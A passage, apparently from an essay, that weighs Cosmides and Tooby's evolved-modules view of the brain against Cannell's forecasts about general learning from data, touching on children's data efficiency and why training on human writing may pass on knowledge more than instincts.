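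Cosmides and Tooby could accept the whole table without changing their minds about the brain. The outcome of Cannell's first forecast shows that a general procedure can learn language and vision from an enormous amount of data, but children have much less. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build useful knowledge into animals, while a network that starts with random connections has to get all of it from training. Evolved modules would also explain why Cannell was only partly right about human-like minds, since training on human writing would pass on people's knowledge more easily than their instincts. Cannell could answer that nobody has yet tried the experiment he had in mind, because these machines have had neither a human body nor a human childhood.
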